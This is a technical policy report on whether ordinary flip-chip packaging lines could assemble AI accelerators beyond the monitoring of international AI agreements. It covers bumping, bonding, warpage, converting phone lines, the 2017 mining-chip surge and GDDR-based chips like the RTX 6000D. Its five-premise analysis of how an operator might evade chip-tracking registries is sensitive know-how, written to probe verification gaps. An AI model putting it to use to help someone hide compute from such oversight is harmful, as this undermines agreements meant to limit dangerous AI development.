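# Ordinary flip-chip assembly equipment as untracked capacity for packaging AI chips

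## What packaging does, and why ordinary assembly equipment matters to AI agreements

Semiconductor packaging turns a bare piece of silicon into a part that can be soldered to a circuit board. A chip plant, or fab, builds many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, and each copy is called a die once it is cut from the wafer. Dies break easily, and their contacts are too close together to connect directly to a circuit board. A packaging plant therefore mounts the die on a small carrier that spreads the contacts out, brings in power, protects the silicon and lets heat escape.

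The research firm TechInsights estimates that assembly machines accounted for 4% of spending on chipmaking equipment in 2025, or about $5.1 billion, while wafer processing accounted for 88% and test for 8%. These estimates appear in the *Annual Report 2025* of Besi, a Dutch company that makes assembly machines. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, go through assembly like every other chip. Some need very unusual packaging, but others can use the kind that goes into phones and PCs.

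### From wafer to working accelerator

Wire bonding, the older way of connecting a die to its carrier, sets the die face up and runs fine wires from its edges to the carrier. In flip-chip assembly, the die lies face down and solder bumps join it directly to the carrier. *The broadest range of flip chip package solutions on the market*, from the American packaging company Amkor, gives the length of the connection as 0.1 mm, compared with 1 to 5 mm for a wire. The bumps can also cover the whole face of the die, which allows more connections and brings power straight to the middle of the circuit. IBM used flip chip in its mainframes in the 1960s, and Amkor has sold it as a service since 1999.

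The work starts while the dies are still on the wafer. A bumping plant deposits solder bumps, or copper pillars tipped with solder, on the dies' contacts. The distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps, called the bump pitch and measured in micrometres (µm), largely determines which machines can handle the die. Technicians then test the dies electrically to find the bad ones, grind the wafer thin and cut it into individual dies.

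A flip-chip bonder picks up each good die, turns it over, aligns it and places it on the substrate. For most processors this is an organic substrate, a layered board of resin and copper whose wiring fans out from the fine contacts of the die to much coarser ones underneath. The joints can be made by mass reflow, in which an oven melts the solder under many placed dies at once, or by thermocompression bonding, in which a machine joins one die at a time with heat and pressure. Thermocompression bonding is slower but suits closely spaced contacts. A resin called underfill then flows into the gap between die and substrate. It keeps the solder joints from cracking when the silicon and the board warm up and expand by different amounts.

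The plant may add a metal lid to carry heat away, and it puts solder balls on the underside. The packages then go through tests, including burn-in, which runs parts under stress to weed out early failures. A separate factory usually solders the finished package to a circuit board with its power supply and, in some designs, its memory. The accelerator is ready to plug into a server only after this step.

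Many chip companies leave packaging and testing to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company, or OSAT. Amkor's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual filing with the American securities regulator, describes how this business works. The customers include "fabless" firms, which design chips but own no factories, as well as fabs and electronics brands that prefer not to run their own packaging lines. Packaging machinery pays only if it stays busy, and demand for chips swings widely. An OSAT can spread the work of its machines across many customers and several markets, whereas a single chip company would leave them idle in a downturn. A flip-chip line at an OSAT is therefore not tied to one product, and an outsider who knows that a company owns such a line still does not know what it is packaging.

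### A phone processor and a leading accelerator

Phone processors typically go into a small flip-chip package, the FCCSP (flip-chip chip-scale package). According to Amkor's *Smaller form factors with improved electrical performance*, these packages measure 1 mm to 25 mm on a side and can be as thin as 0.35 mm. Amkor builds many at a time on strips and offers both mass reflow and thermocompression. The memory often sits on top of the processor. *Flip Chip FBGA (fcCSP)*, a data sheet from STATS ChipPAC, another OSAT, describes a phone processor as the bottom half of a stack, with contacts around its upper edge for a second package.

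PC processors and graphics chips use a larger, related package, the FCBGA (flip-chip ball grid array). Amkor's *Improve electrical performance and incorporate higher IC functionality* lists limits of 31 mm for dies and 67.5 mm for packages, with a bump pitch of at least 90 µm where the bumps form a full grid. A lithography scanner can print an area of at most about 25.5 by 32.5 mm in one exposure, so an FCBGA line built to Amkor's limits could take all but the longest dies that a fab can make.

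A leading AI accelerator holds several large dies in one package. The dominant packaging method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also fabricates most advanced logic chips. Processor dies sit beside stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring between the dies and the organic substrate. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes the usual order of work. A wafer fab makes the silicon interposers. The dies go onto the interposer wafer through tiny bumps at a pitch of roughly 30 to 60 µm. TSMC then cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each module on a substrate. The paper's test package measured 70 by 76 mm and carried three processor dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC's product page, *CoWoS*, lists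 one-piece silicon interposers of up to about 2,700 mm². That is more than four times the area of the largest FCCSP that Amkor offers.

AI chips are packaged this way because the processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. According to SemiWiki, an industry website, a silicon interposer has wiring lines only a few micrometres apart, far closer together than an organic substrate allows, which makes room for thousands of parallel connections between the processor and HBM. Memory outside the package has fewer and longer connections.

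A designer can accept that handicap, as graphics card designers do when they use GDDR, graphics memory that comes in its own packages and sits on the circuit board close to the processor. An AI chip that uses GDDR needs no interposer and no HBM. Here, "lower-grade AI package" means an accelerator package of this general kind, made on ordinary flip-chip equipment, with neither a silicon interposer nor a silicon bridge (a small piece of silicon wiring that links two neighbouring dies).

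The two kinds of package are less distinct than they seem. Mounting a finished CoWoS module on its substrate is a flip-chip step. Amkor offers phone packages with a single row of bumps 50 µm apart, which is within the range that Hu and colleagues give for CoWoS, although a single row is easier to manage than a dense field of bumps. Besi reports that its flip-chip machines gained share in the market for CoWoS-type AI packages in 2025. An ordinary line has at least some of the machines on the list, but it lacks the interposer and the ability to mount chips on it at good yield (the share of units that come out working).

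### Why an agreement would watch packaging

Proposals for international limits on AI development mostly work by controlling chips, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) base their case for tracking new chips on how few suppliers there are. TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging, and no alternative has comparable scale or yield. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. With only a handful of fabs, packaging facilities and memory producers to monitor, they argue, inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and could halt production if tracking failed. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also includes packaging among its monitored activities,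 and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes documented custody along the whole chip supply chain.

The claim of concentration is fair for the leading packages, though it is becoming less so. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reports that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023 and that orders have spilled over to OSATs such as SPIL and Amkor, even as TSMC plans to expand its capacity by more than 60% by 2027. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, describes the same spillover reaching ASE, a large Taiwanese OSAT. The spillover was still modest in 2025, when the trade publication DIGITIMES expected around 8% of high-end cloud accelerators to use what it calls "CoWoS-like" packaging. But in May 2025 Besi counted 28 planned advanced-packaging plants, seven of them in China and six in the United States.

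OSATs and chip companies in many countries run ordinary flip-chip packaging lines, and the fleet is large, so "a handful of facilities" is wrong for this kind of packaging. This need not be a problem for an agreement that covers only frontier accelerators in today's form. It matters once weaker chips count, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they may, because the computing power needed for a dangerous AI system could fall over time. They consider covert fabs infeasible for frontier chips at present because of their size and complexity, and they add that tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips would help as the threshold drops. A packaging line is a far smaller undertaking than a fab, so it is a natural place to look for any gap in the scheme.

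### The argument in five premises

The worry is that someone could escape an agreement's monitoring by packaging AI chips on machines that no authority tracks. This worry rests on five premises.

1. Ordinary flip-chip lines can package useful AI chips. The chips may be worse than the leading ones, but enough of them together must add up to computing power that an agreement would want to limit.
2. A tiny part of the fleet would do. The fleet here is the installed base, meaning all machines of the kind that are in place and usable, whoever owns them.
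3. Buyers can acquire machines, or owners can move them, with little trace.
4. The operator can get the other inputs, among them dies, substrates, memory, test equipment and people who know the process.
5. No feasible registry would let inspectors notice. A registry is an official record of machines or sites, with their owners and locations, that inspectors can check.

The argument needs all five, but some are harder to establish than others. Products already on sale largely answer the engineering question of whether an ordinary line can package a useful chip. The claim about registries is a negative one about institutions that do not exist yet, so evidence can at most show how hard a particular design would be to run.

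They also affect each other. The smaller the share of the fleet that would suffice, the more complete a registry has to be, since a record that covers 99% of machines is of little use if the missing 1% is enough. Control over the supply of other inputs can make the registry less important. A packaging line needs dies made elsewhere, so if inspectors follow every AI die from the moment a fab finishes it, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, a hidden line has nothing to package, and it hardly matters who owns the bonders. Hidden packaging becomes a problem where dies have escaped that tracking, or where the rules never classed them as AI dies. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal, for example, leaves consumer graphics chips out of scope.

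### Machines, qualified lines and output

Estimates of packaging capacity can easily conflate owning machines, having a line qualified for a product, and producing working accelerators in volume, even though the differences are large enough to change the conclusion.

A packaging line is qualified when it has made a particular package from a particular die and substrate, and samples have passed agreed reliability tests. A company can own the bonders, ovens and other machines without having reached that point. Amkor's FCBGA page shows how specific qualification is. It lists dies from the 7 nm generation and older as qualified, 5 nm dies as still "in qualification", and packages of 85 mm as "in development". Amkor clearly owned flip-chip bonders at the time, but it was still working out what it could promise customers to do with them.

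Hu and colleagues tested a newer CoWoS design that replaces the single large interposer with several silicon bridges. They put it through 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 °C and 125 °C, 264 hours of hot, humid air and 1,500 hours of storage at 150 °C. The storage test alone lasts about two months. The design passed, which shows that a well-made sample survives but not what share of packages come out well made. Defects were the reason Hu and colleagues had turned to bridges, because very large interposers had too many of them.

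Producing in volume is harder still, because it requires steady yield and enough dies, substrates, memory and test time to keep the line running. TSMC has the machines and the qualified processes, and has produced CoWoS since 2012, yet it has been unable to meet demand for years.

A count of bonders therefore gives a ceiling on what a fleet could produce, and probably a high one. But a hidden operator would not face every hurdle that an OSAT does. Commercial customers insist on long qualification because failures in the field lose them money and damage their reputations. A government that wants some tens of thousands of accelerators for its own use could skip much of the testing, run the chips and replace those that fail. It would still have to learn to make good joints, because each failed joint can waste a die, and dies would probably be the hardest thing for it to replace.

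## How a flip-chip line works and what it takes to convert one

A flip-chip line is a row of separate machines, often from several makers, and a fault at any of them can ruin a good die. Some of these machines handle phone chips and large processors equally well, while others suit only one.

### From wafer to tested package

Bumping comes first and has more in common with chip fabrication than with assembly. *Fine Pitch Flip Chip Technology* (Perfecto, 2025), an IBM Research lecture, describes the sequence. The plant coats the finished wafer with a thin metal film, covers the film with a light-sensitive resist, opens holes in the resist over the contacts, and plates copper, nickel and tin-silver solder into the holes. It then strips the resist, etches away the exposed film and melts the solder into rounded caps. The etch can cut sideways under the metal, by about 4 µm in one of Perfecto's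 examples. This matters little for a bump 100 µm wide, but it removes about a third of the width at the base of a 25 µm pillar. OSATs sell bumping as a service, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Shortages Hit Packaging Biz*, so an assembly line can use wafers bumped at another plant.

A grinder thins the wafer from the back, and a saw with a diamond blade cuts it into dies, which stay in place on sticky film stretched over a frame. The usual damage is chipping along the cut edges, which can grow into cracks later as the package heats and cools. Phone makers want very thin dies, but an accelerator's dies can stay close to the full thickness of the wafer, roughly three-quarters of a millimetre, which makes them stiffer and easier to handle.

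The frame of dies then goes into the flip-chip bonder. A needle pushes one die up from the film, a suction head picks it up and turns it over, and a second head takes hold of its back. This head dips the bumps into a thin layer of flux, carries the die past an upward-looking camera that finds the bumps, and sets it down on the substrate. *Soldering and Bonding in Contemporary Electronic Device Packaging*, a 2025 review, describes the same order of dipping and placing for solder bumps. The flux removes oxide from the solder so it can spread over the pads, and its stickiness holds the die in place on the way to the oven. Bumps without flux may not join, and too much flux leaves residue.

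Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX*, a product page for one of the company's current bonders, lists a placement accuracy of ±4 µm at three sigma, so about 99.7% of placements fall within that distance on each axis. The machine places up to 10,000 dies an hour, weighs 2.1 tonnes and occupies less than two square metres of floor. Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM hS* describes a faster model that places up to 16,000 an hour at the same accuracy. These are the maker's best figures, and the real speed depends on the product being assembled. Typical faults at this step are a missed pick, a die cracked by the needle, and a misplaced die.

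A conveyor carries the loaded substrates through the reflow oven, which heats them past the solder's melting point, about 220 °C, keeps them above it for about a minute, and then cools them. Many dies go through together, so the oven adds little to the cost of each. A bump that fails to join leaves an open circuit, and solder that bridges neighbouring bumps causes a short.

Next, a washer or a plasma chamber removes the remaining flux. Perfecto warns that flux is very difficult to remove from between fine pillars, and that residue leaves voids in the underfill or keeps it from sticking. A dispenser needle then lays a line of liquid underfill resin along the edge of the die, and capillary action draws it into the gap. An oven cures the resin, typically for an hour or more.

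Large processors usually get a metal lid at this point, with a heat-conducting paste or pad between lid and die. Gaps in that layer create hot spots. Small packages usually go into a moulding press instead, where a whole strip of them is covered in plastic compound. Chuang and Chen (2022), in *Study on the Strip Warpage Issues Encountered in the Flip-Chip Process*, followed a strip of 119 units through such a line. The compound went in at 175 °C. The strip stayed almost flat while hot but bowed by 7 mm along its length when it cooled to room temperature. It then spent another 240 minutes at 175 °C to harden the compound fully.

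For ball attach, a machine puts flux on the underside of the package, sets a solder ball on each pad and sends the package through an oven again. The balls measure 0.5 to 0.9 mm, according to Perfecto, so they are easier to place than the die. Common faults include missing balls and an underside so bowed that some balls cannot reach the circuit board. If the packages are still on a strip, a saw cuts them apart.

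Finally, a handler presses each package into a socket, and a tester runs the chip. Plants also inspect samples during assembly with X-rays, which reveal shorts, and with acoustic microscopes, which reveal voids and cracks under the die. A line without these instruments could still make packages, but its operators would discover a bad oven setting only after it had spoiled a batch.

### How molten solder corrects a misplaced die

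The bonder does not have to place the die exactly, because surface tension in the molten solder pulls it into alignment. Surface tension makes a liquid take the shape with the smallest surface area that its boundaries allow. Each molten bump is attached to the die above and a pad below. If the die sits 10 µm too far to the left, every bump leans, and a leaning column has more surface area than an upright one, so the tension pulls the die back. For small errors, the pull is proportional to the error, and the pulls of thousands of bumps add up. The die floats on the liquid solder, so it slides easily until the columns are upright, and the cooling solder then fixes it in place.

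This works only if each bump touches its own pad and the flux has cleaned both surfaces, which is easy with coarse bumps. *Advances in waveguide to waveguide couplers for 3D integrated photonic packaging*, a review covering bonding methods, notes that ordinary solder bumps can give high yield even when placement is quite poor.

Old machines therefore remain useful. *BESI / DATACON 2200 APM+*, a listing on Moov, a marketplace for used chipmaking equipment, includes bonders from 2004 and 2005. The model's stated accuracy is 10 µm, less than half as good as that of Besi's current machines. But at a bump pitch of 150 µm, 10 µm is only 7% of the distance from one bump to the next. For coarse solder bumps, the main improvements in the twenty years since then have been in speed and process control.

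### Thermal mismatch and warpage

Large dies are harder to join than small ones because silicon and organic substrates expand by different amounts. The difference in movement at any point under the die is

ΔL = r × Δα × ΔT

where r is the distance from the centre of the die, Δα is the difference between the two materials' expansion per degree, and ΔT is the change in temperature. The centre stays put, and the corners move most.

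The corners of a die 25 mm square are 17.7 mm from its centre. Perfecto gives an expansion of 2.7 parts per million per °C for the chip and 16 for the laminate, a difference of 13.3. Laminates vary, and 14 is a reasonable round figure. The temperature drops about 190 °C between the solder's freezing point and room temperature, so the mismatch at the corner is 17.7 mm × 14 parts per million per °C × 190 °C, or about 47 µm. The same calculation gives 19 µm for a phone die 10 mm square and 55 µm for a die that fills the whole field of a lithography scanner.

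If the die and substrate both stayed flat, a corner joint 75 µm tall would have to lean sideways by almost two-thirds of its height, which solder cannot withstand repeatedly. In practice the two layers bend together, like the two-metal strip in a thermostat, and this bending, called warpage, relieves part of the strain. For a gentle curve of radius R, the height difference between the centre and a point at distance r is about r²/(2R), so the corner of a 25 mm die is about six times as far out of plane as the corner of a 10 mm die with the same curvature.

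Warpage causes open joints in the oven. The substrate changes shape as it heats, and if a corner of the die has lifted away from its pads when the solder melts, the bumps there melt and refreeze without touching the pads. Small bumps make this more likely because they hold less solder to bridge a gap, and Perfecto shows opens of this kind. Even joints that form properly can pull hard enough during cooling to crack the brittle insulating layers inside the chip. Engineers call these cracks white bumps, after the bright spots they leave in acoustic images.

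Thickness helps limit warpage. In Chuang and Chen's simulations of a moulded strip, die and substrate thickness affected warpage most, ahead of the amount of moulding compound and the moulding temperature. Their model matched measured warpage to within 8%. They studied small packages on a strip, so their figures do not apply to a large processor, but the physics is the same, and an AI package can be made thick. FCBGA substrates usually have a stiff core to resist warping. At the other extreme of size, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports severe warpage in an experimental Intel package 240 mm on a side.

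So packaging large dies takes skill in choosing materials and oven settings. This skill is widespread, and Amkor lists a limit of 31 mm for FCBGA dies, well above 25 mm. A crew that had only built phone packages would still have to learn this skill, and would probably ruin dies while learning.

### Where thermocompression takes over

The same mismatch occurs in the other direction as the parts heat up. By the time the solder melts, the corner pads under a 25 mm die have moved outwards by nearly 50 µm relative to the bumps placed on them. If the bumps are 150 µm apart, that is a third of the pitch and the solder can still join to its pad, but if they are 40 µm apart, a corner bump would sit over its neighbour's pad unless the designer had shrunk the pad pattern in advance. Fine bumps also contain little solder, so they pull the die into line more weakly. Their copper pillars do not melt, so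 they cannot even out differences in height.

Thermocompression reduces this problem by heating the die more than the substrate. The bonder holds the die flat and heats it from above. Perfecto gives a head temperature above 300 °C and a substrate temperature above 70 °C. If the die reached 300 °C and the substrate only 70 °C, starting from 25 °C, each would expand by about 13 µm at the corner of a 25 mm die, leaving almost no mismatch. Real substrates warm up near the joint, so the match is never that good, but the unequal heating still reduces both misalignment and stress. The head also controls the height of the joint while the solder is liquid. According to *Advances in waveguide to waveguide couplers for 3D integrated photonic packaging*, the pressure helps to prevent or remove oxide films that would spoil the electrical contact.

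Thermocompression bonding is slower because each die occupies the machine until its joints are solid. Besi's undated brochure *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* compares the company's own models. The thermocompression bonder places dies to within 2 µm but handles 1,000 an hour when they need dipping in flux. The mass-reflow bonder places them to within 5 µm and handles more than 9,000 an hour.

Perfecto sorts bumps roughly as follows.

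| Bump | Pitch | Usual joining method |
|---|---|---|
| Solder bump | above about 110 µm | mass reflow |
| Copper pillar tipped with solder | 55 to 100 µm | mass reflow or thermocompression |
| Micro-pillar | 15 to 40 µm | thermocompression |

The smallest bump pitch that mass reflow can handle depends on the die and substrate. Garrou (2014), in a trade column, reported that most OSAT roadmaps put the limit at about 40 µm, below which neighbouring joints tend to short. That was a planning figure for favourable cases, and large or thin dies can require thermocompression at much wider pitches. Intel began using thermocompression in high-volume manufacturing in 2014, when thinner dies and substrates were warping in the oven (Garrou 2015, *IFTLE 247 ECTC part 3*). Perfecto likewise says that large dies on badly warped substrates need thermocompression for good yield.

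Laser-assisted bonding is a method in between, in which a laser briefly heats the die and leaves most of the substrate cool. A 2020 article in Chip Scale Review reported that it was already in mass production and had passed qualification at a 90 µm pitch with very small contacts and no loss of yield. The article shows that some manufacturers preferred gentler heating even at pitches that a reflow oven can handle in principle. Its dismissal of thermocompression as too slow to remain attractive now looks mistaken, since Besi reported in February 2026 that five customers had adopted its newest thermocompression machine.

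In a package with no interposer or bridge, the bonder's pitch limit matters less because the organic laminate substrate reaches its own limit before mass reflow does. Perfecto puts the laminate's minimum bump pitch at 90 µm, the same as Amkor's limit for a full grid of bumps on an FCBGA. Any die with bumps coarse enough for such a substrate can therefore be attached in a reflow oven, provided warpage stays under control. HBM needs an interposer or a bridge mainly because its contacts are 55 µm apart, too close together for the laminate, and a more accurate bonder would not change this.

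### Turning a phone line into a line for large processors

Lines that package phone chips are the natural candidates for conversion because there are many of them and demand from phone makers fluctuates. Much of the equipment carries over to AI chips, and the biggest differences are in the steps after the oven.

| Step | Phone line (FCCSP) | Large-processor line (FCBGA) | Effect of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
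| Grinding, sawing | Thin, small dies | Thicker, larger dies | Machines carry over |
| Bonding | Strips of many units | Single substrates in trays | Carries over if the model accepts the die size; needs new pick-up tools, flux plates and trays |
| Reflow, cleaning | Light parts that heat quickly | Heavy parts that heat slowly | Machines carry over with new settings |
| Underfill | Often moulding compound | Liquid resin | Line may need dispensers |
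| Protection | Moulding press | Lid and thermal material | Press and moulds fall idle; line needs lid equipment |
| Ball attach | Small balls on strips | Larger balls on single packages | Needs new tooling |
| Separation | Saw cuts strip apart | No step | Package saw falls idle |
| Test | A few watts per chip | Up to hundreds of watts | Needs new sockets, boards and cooling, often new testers |

The bonder is the most adaptable machine on the list, though the exact model matters. Besi lists the advX for dies of 0.3 to 40 mm, for both FCBGA and FCCSP, and for single substrates in trays (called boats) as well as strips. *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced* describes an otherwise very similar Besi model that is listed only for dies up to 20 mm, so a 25 mm die is outside its stated range. The camera that inspects the bumps from below covers an area 12 mm square on the smaller-die model and 23 mm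 square on the advX. A modification might let the smaller-die model take larger dies, but a buyer could not assume so. A bonder's age is not a reliable sign of the die sizes it can handle, since the twenty-year-old model in the Moov listing takes dies of up to 50 mm.

Machines with the same family name can have quite different capabilities. EPP Europe's *Flip chip platform doubles capacity*, a trade report on an earlier Datacon 8800, describes a machine that placed up to 10,000 dies an hour to within 10 µm and could handle everything from solder bumps to thermocompression. Estimating what a fleet can package therefore requires knowing each machine's factory configuration and what its owner has since added, as well as its model name.

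Underfill takes longer under a large die, and the standard formula for a liquid drawn between two parallel plates shows by how much:

t = 3ηL² / (hγ cos θ)

Here t is the filling time, η the viscosity of the resin, L the distance it must travel, h the height of the gap, γ the surface tension and θ the angle at which the liquid meets the surface. The time grows with the square of the distance, so a die 25 mm across takes about six times as long to fill as one 10 mm across. With plausible values for a warm resin and a 70 µm gap, the larger die takes roughly 100 seconds and the smaller one roughly 16. The bumps obstruct the flow and increase both times. Fine pitches slow filling further because smaller bumps leave a lower gap. *Advanced 3D Through-Si-Via and Solder Bumping Technology*, a 2023 review, gives this as one reason for using tall copper pillars. A plant can make up for slow filling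 by buying a few more dispensers, which are ordinary factory machines.

The moulding press is the largest piece of equipment that a converted line no longer needs. Its moulds fit a particular strip, and a lidded processor package does not need moulding. A few manufacturers do mould large flip-chip packages, but that requires new moulds and a compound that will not warp the package. Test equipment is the hardest to replace. A socket and test board for a phone chip fit nothing else, and a handler built for chips that draw a few watts cannot cool one that draws hundreds. An operator with low standards could plug finished packages into their circuit boards and see whether they run, but would have to scrap or rework a board for each bad package.

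Companies seldom publish how long such a conversion takes or what yield a converted line reaches at first. Besi quotes four weeks to deliver a mass-reflow bonder and eight to ten for a thermocompression bonder, although these lead times come from the undated brochure and would be longer in a busy market. The high-temperature storage test that Hu and colleagues ran on their package takes two months alone. A commercial customer would therefore expect to wait at least several months from the decision to convert until the first approved product.

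A phone crew's yield would drop on large dies even if its workmanship stayed the same, because a large die has more joints that can fail. If each joint fails independently with probability p, the share of packages with no failed joint is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of joints. A full grid at 150 µm pitch puts about 4,400 bumps on a die 10 mm square and about 27,800 on one 25 mm square. If one joint in 100,000 fails, 96% of the small packages have no failed joint, but only 76% of the large ones do. This estimate overstates the loss because many bumps supply power in parallel and a chip can survive losing some of them, but it also leaves out the extra failures that warpage causes at the corners of a large die.

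An operator can also avoid conversion by choosing a chip small enough for an unmodified phone-chip line. Something close to this has already happened on a large scale.

### Cryptocurrency chips in 2017

When cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, buyers rushed to get mining machines, which earn coins by performing vast numbers of simple calculations. Bitcoin miners used chips built only for mining, and miners of other currencies often used graphics processors. OSATs packaged both on their ordinary flip-chip lines, putting the mining chips in FCCSPs and the graphics processors in FCBGAs. In a 2018 article for SEMI, the trade association of the chip equipment industry, two analysts reported that several OSATs, including major Taiwanese and Chinese ones, owed part of their 2017 revenue growth directly to this work.

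CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO*, citing the company's prospectus, reports that Bitmain, the biggest maker of mining machines, sold 260,000 machines in 2016 and 1.62 million in 2017. Each machine held many chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Counting On Cryptocurrency* reports that strong demand for packaging and test began in the second half of 2017 and that orders for FCCSP substrates boomed. The mainstream mining chips were made on 14 and 16 nm processes, which were then close to the leading edge.

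OSATs seem to have met much of this demand with machines they already had, which could go back to packaging other customers' chips when mining orders fell. TechSearch International, a packaging research firm, observed in 2018 that few companies were willing to add foundry, substrate or assembly capacity for such an unpredictable product, though many enjoyed the windfall. Their caution was sensible, as orders were already weakening. Ho's *OSAT firms see flip-chip package orders eroded by digital coin price swings* reported trouble for Taiwanese OSATs by April 2018, and analysts writing for SEMI saw assembly for mining slow considerably in the first half of that year.

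The episode is good evidence that a shared fleet can take on a surge of computing chips within months, but weaker evidence about converting lines. Mining chips are small and need no HBM, and OSATs were already packaging both them and graphics processors before the boom. As far as these accounts show, each line took on extra work only in package types it already handled, and no OSAT had to convert a line for phone chips to handle 25 mm dies. An AI chip that fits into an FCCSP would be a close parallel to the mining chips, while a large one in an FCBGA would depend on lines like those that packaged graphics processors in 2017.

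The wave was also easy for analysts to see in company revenues and substrate orders, but it involved millions of machines, and the companies had no reason to hide.

### Besi and the market for 2.5D assembly

The 2025 orders of Besi, a leading supplier, show the overlap between ordinary and AI equipment. In *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), chief executive Richard Blickman says Besi "gained significant share" in AI-related 2.5D assembly (used for packages like CoWoS) with both its flip-chip machines and its multi-module die attach systems, which place several different parts in one package. AI accounted for about half of Besi's orders in 2025, and demand for 2.5D capacity came largely from Asian subcontractors. Sales for mobile, automotive and industrial uses fell.

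Besi does not say which machines it sold for this work, how large their share became or which steps they perform, but the structure of a 2.5D package suggests where they fit. In Perfecto's example, the bumps between the dies and the interposer are 40 to 55 µm apart, while those between the interposer and the substrate are 165 µm apart. The wider spacing is coarser than many ordinary graphics processors need, so mounting the finished module on the substrate requires no special accuracy. However, the module can be too large for the advX, which handles parts up to 40 mm on a side. TSMC's largest one-piece interposers would measure about 52 mm on a side if they were square. The finer joints between the dies and the interposer are less clearly beyond the advX than they once were, because Besi also lists placing chips on wafers for one type of advanced package among the machine's uses.

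AI packaging lines therefore do not necessarily use special bonders, and a bonder sold to a phone packager could later be used on AI chips. But a company needs much more than the bonder to make a 2.5D package, because joining several dies to an interposer is difficult even for experienced firms. According to SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, graphics cards built around AMD's Fiji processor, an early product with an interposer, failed quite often because some bonds were imperfect and broke after repeated heating and cooling. Manufacturers have since improved the process, but SemiAnalysis says they have not entirely solved the problem.

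## Which AI chips an ordinary line can package, and how well they perform

An ordinary flip-chip line can attach almost any processor die, so what it can package depends mostly on the memory. Leading accelerators use HBM, which needs finer wiring than an organic substrate has. *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, an Electronic Design article by Kevin Donnelly of the chip company Eliyan, gives figures that show the gap. An HBM3 stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 connections, and a newer HBM4 stack uses 2,048. Two stacks fit along a 25 mm edge of the processor die. Each HBM4 stack therefore has 12.5 mm of edge for 2,048 data wires, or one wire every 6 µm if they all run in a single layer. A silicon interposer can fit wires this close together. On an organic substrate, a wire and the gap beside it usually take up about 20 µm, and the stack's contacts are also too close together for the substrate.

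HBM needs so many wires because each one is fairly slow. At 8 Gb/s per wire, an HBM4 stack delivers about 2 TB/s. A designer without an interposer can use fewer, faster wires, keep the data on the processor die, or spread the work over several dies.

### One large die with memory on the board

A graphics processor with GDDR memory is the simplest AI chip for an ordinary line to package. The line attaches one die to one substrate, and the memory goes onto the circuit board later.

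GDDR gets its speed by driving a small number of wires hard. Nvidia lists its RTX Pro 6000 workstation card with 96 GB of GDDR7 and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. The card has 512 data wires, so each wire carries 28 Gb/s:

512 × 28 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s

The processor on this card, the GB202, covers about 750 mm², close to the largest die that a lithography scanner can print. Nvidia also uses it in the RTX 5090, a gaming card, so packaging it is part of consumer-electronics manufacturing.

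In 2025 Nvidia prepared a version of this card for China because, according to heise online's *Cat and mouse*, the US government had tied its export limits to memory speed and the speed of links between processors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000D (B40) Blackwell GPUs*, drawing on Reuters and the Chinese broker GF Securities, described a server processor with GDDR7 instead of HBM and without CoWoS packaging, probably made from the GB202. Journalists have called it the B40, the RTX 6000D and the RTX Pro 6000D. One early report treated the last two as separate products, but later coverage uses the names interchangeably.

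A system builder in China took apart an RTX 6000D. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown*, the card has 84 GB of GDDR7 in 28 chips of 3 GB each, on a 448-bit bus. The memory chips sit on both sides of the board in pairs that share wires, which doubles the capacity without adding bandwidth. The processor has 19,968 working cores, compared with 24,064 on the full card.

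Published figures for its bandwidth range from 1,100 to about 1,570 GB/s. Dividing each figure by the 448 wires shows what it implies.

| Reported bandwidth | Implied speed per wire | Where the figure fits |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,100 GB/s | 19.6 Gb/s | Pre-launch report; slower than the memory on either full card |
| 1,398 GB/s | 25.0 Gb/s | Same speed as the full server card |
| about 1,570 GB/s | 28.0 Gb/s | Same speed as the full workstation card |

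The lowest figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025), which relayed a DigiTimes report from before the launch and may describe an earlier plan. The highest, in Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*, is what the workstation card would deliver on the narrower bus. But the 6000D is a server card without fans, and Nvidia's data sheet for the full server card gives 1,597 GB/s on 512 wires, which comes to 1,397 GB/s on 448. That almost exactly matches the 1,398 GB/s that Reuters reported at launch, in CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025). The 1,398 GB/s figure is therefore very probably right, and the US threshold of 1.4 TB/s, which Reuters also noted, explains it. The full workstation card, with the same kind of packaging, has 28% more memory bandwidth.

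The 6000D also lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between processors, so its cards communicate over PCIe, the standard slot connection in servers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 128 GB/s for a full-width PCIe 5 slot, counting both directions. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives 1.8 TB/s for the NVLink of Nvidia's B200, a leading HBM accelerator, or 14 times as much. The 6000D lacks NVLink because Nvidia designed its processor, the GB202, without it. The packaging did not require this, and another designer could add a faster link to a similar die.

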